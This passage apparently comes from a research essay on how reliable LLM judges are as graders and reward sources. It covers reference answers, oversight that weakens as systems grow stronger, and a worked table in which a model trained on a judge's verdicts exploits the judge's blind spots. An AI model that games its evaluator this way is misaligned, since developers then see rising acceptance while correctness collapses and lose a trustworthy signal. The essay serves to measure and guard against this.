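of the answers. It loses eight points through no fault of its own. But a judge with the same faulty key in its prompt may match almost every label, which makes references look more useful than they are.

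There is evidence for this worry. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the models' arguments exposed cases where the tests didn't match the instructions, and the researchers corrected these in a new version. Feng and colleagues found that, on complex tasks, human verdicts on a pair of answers also conflicted about a third of the time when the order of the answers changed.

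Incomplete references can also lead a judge to reject correct work, as they did in Kumar and colleagues' news-summary tests. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports the same problem with short answers. If people who notice such omissions provide the gold labels, a test that supplies references could understate how well the judge would do without references.

Judges also improve along with other models. In the hypothetical example, a better judge that could solve 80% of the frontier questions would be 88% accurate without references, even if it did no better on the ones it couldn't solve. Results from 2024 may therefore understate what a current judge can do. Much frontier work may also be routine for a strong judge, even if the hardest part is not.

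But the systems judges oversee also improve. Elasky and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise. They also cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who tested several forms of oversight in four games, including debate and finding backdoors in code. In every form, the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw got stronger. I expect better judges to handle much of today's frontier work, but they may not keep up with the work of future models.

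### When models train against the judge

A judge's accuracy can also fall when developers use its verdicts as training rewards, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In a typical test, the judge grades answers from models that have never trained on its verdicts.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct, 88% contain ordinary mistakes, and 2% contain a kind of mistake that the judge can't detect. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 5% of those with ordinary mistakes and all of those with undetectable ones. In each round of training, each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

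| Rounds of training | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 10% | 93% |
| 3 | 92% | 78% | 71% |
| 20 | 96% | 38% | 34% |

The judge hasn't changed, but its accuracy has fallen from 93% to 34% because the model now gives mostly answers that the judge gets wrong. A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would think training was still going well after 20 rounds, when more than half the answers were wrong. Real training is more complicated, and common methods limit how far a model can move from its starting point. The developer could also stop after three rounds, when the model is much better than it was. But the developer would need some gold labels to choose when to stop, as was the case in the experiments of Burns and colleagues.

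Correct references would reduce this problem. Without them, judging is also harder in training than in many tests, because the judge often has to choose among several answers from the same model, which tend to be similar in quality. When Feng and colleagues imitated this by taking all six answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judges were about three times as inconsistent as with answers from six different models.

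Elasky and colleagues point out that a judge's two kinds of error affect training differently. Rejecting a good answer only denies the model a reward, but accepting a bad one teaches it that flawed reasoning is acceptable. They measured how well judges labelled answers but didn't train a model on the results. Burns and colleagues likewise left open whether their weakly supervised reward models would withstand use in training. Yang and colleagues warn that a model and its judge can adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stalls or declines. They recommend measuring the quality of the feedback separately from the model's ability.

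### What a test should report

Researchers should test a judge on the same answers with and without references and report both results. If they report only the result with references, they should describe it as a measure of how well the judge compares answers with a reference. The 99.31% agreement in *KCSAT-ML* is a good result of that kind, and it supports using GPT-5 to mark that benchmark.

They should also report results separately for questions the judge can and can't answer. To sort the questions, they can ask the judge each one several times before it sees any candidate answers, since a single attempt may succeed or fail by luck. A developer can then estimate the judge's accuracy for a different mix of questions. If $A_1$ is its accuracy on the questions it can answer, $A_0$ its accuracy on the others and $s$ the expected share of judge-solvable questions, the estimate is

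$$sA_1 + (1-s)A_0$$

The developer may have to guess $s$, but can try several values. Doing so is more useful than relying on an average that depends on which questions were in the test.

The test needs enough questions that the judge can't answer. If a test has 200 questions and the judge can solve 90% of them, only 20 are left to measure its accuracy on questions it can't solve. If it gets 12 of those 20 verdicts right, the estimate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Adding 200 easy questions would make the overall average more precise, but not the estimate for hard ones. Researchers should add hard questions and state how many they used.

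Results should also show how accuracy changes as questions get harder. If a judge's accuracy without references falls from 95% to 80% to 65% across three levels of difficulty, a developer should expect it to fall further on harder questions, though the test can't show how far. If accuracy instead stays near 80% at all but the easiest level, the developer has more reason for confidence. Difficulty estimates based on models' results, like those of Kordi and colleagues, probably suit this purpose better than human ratings. But Kordi and colleagues caution that such estimates may change as models improve, and that their conclusions may not apply in fields without reliable correct answers.

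When a judge supplies rewards in training, developers should repeat the test with answers from the model being trained. Several times during training, they should have experts grade a random sample, including answers that the judge accepted. If the judge accepts more answers over time while the experts accept fewer, the developers should stop training on its verdicts.
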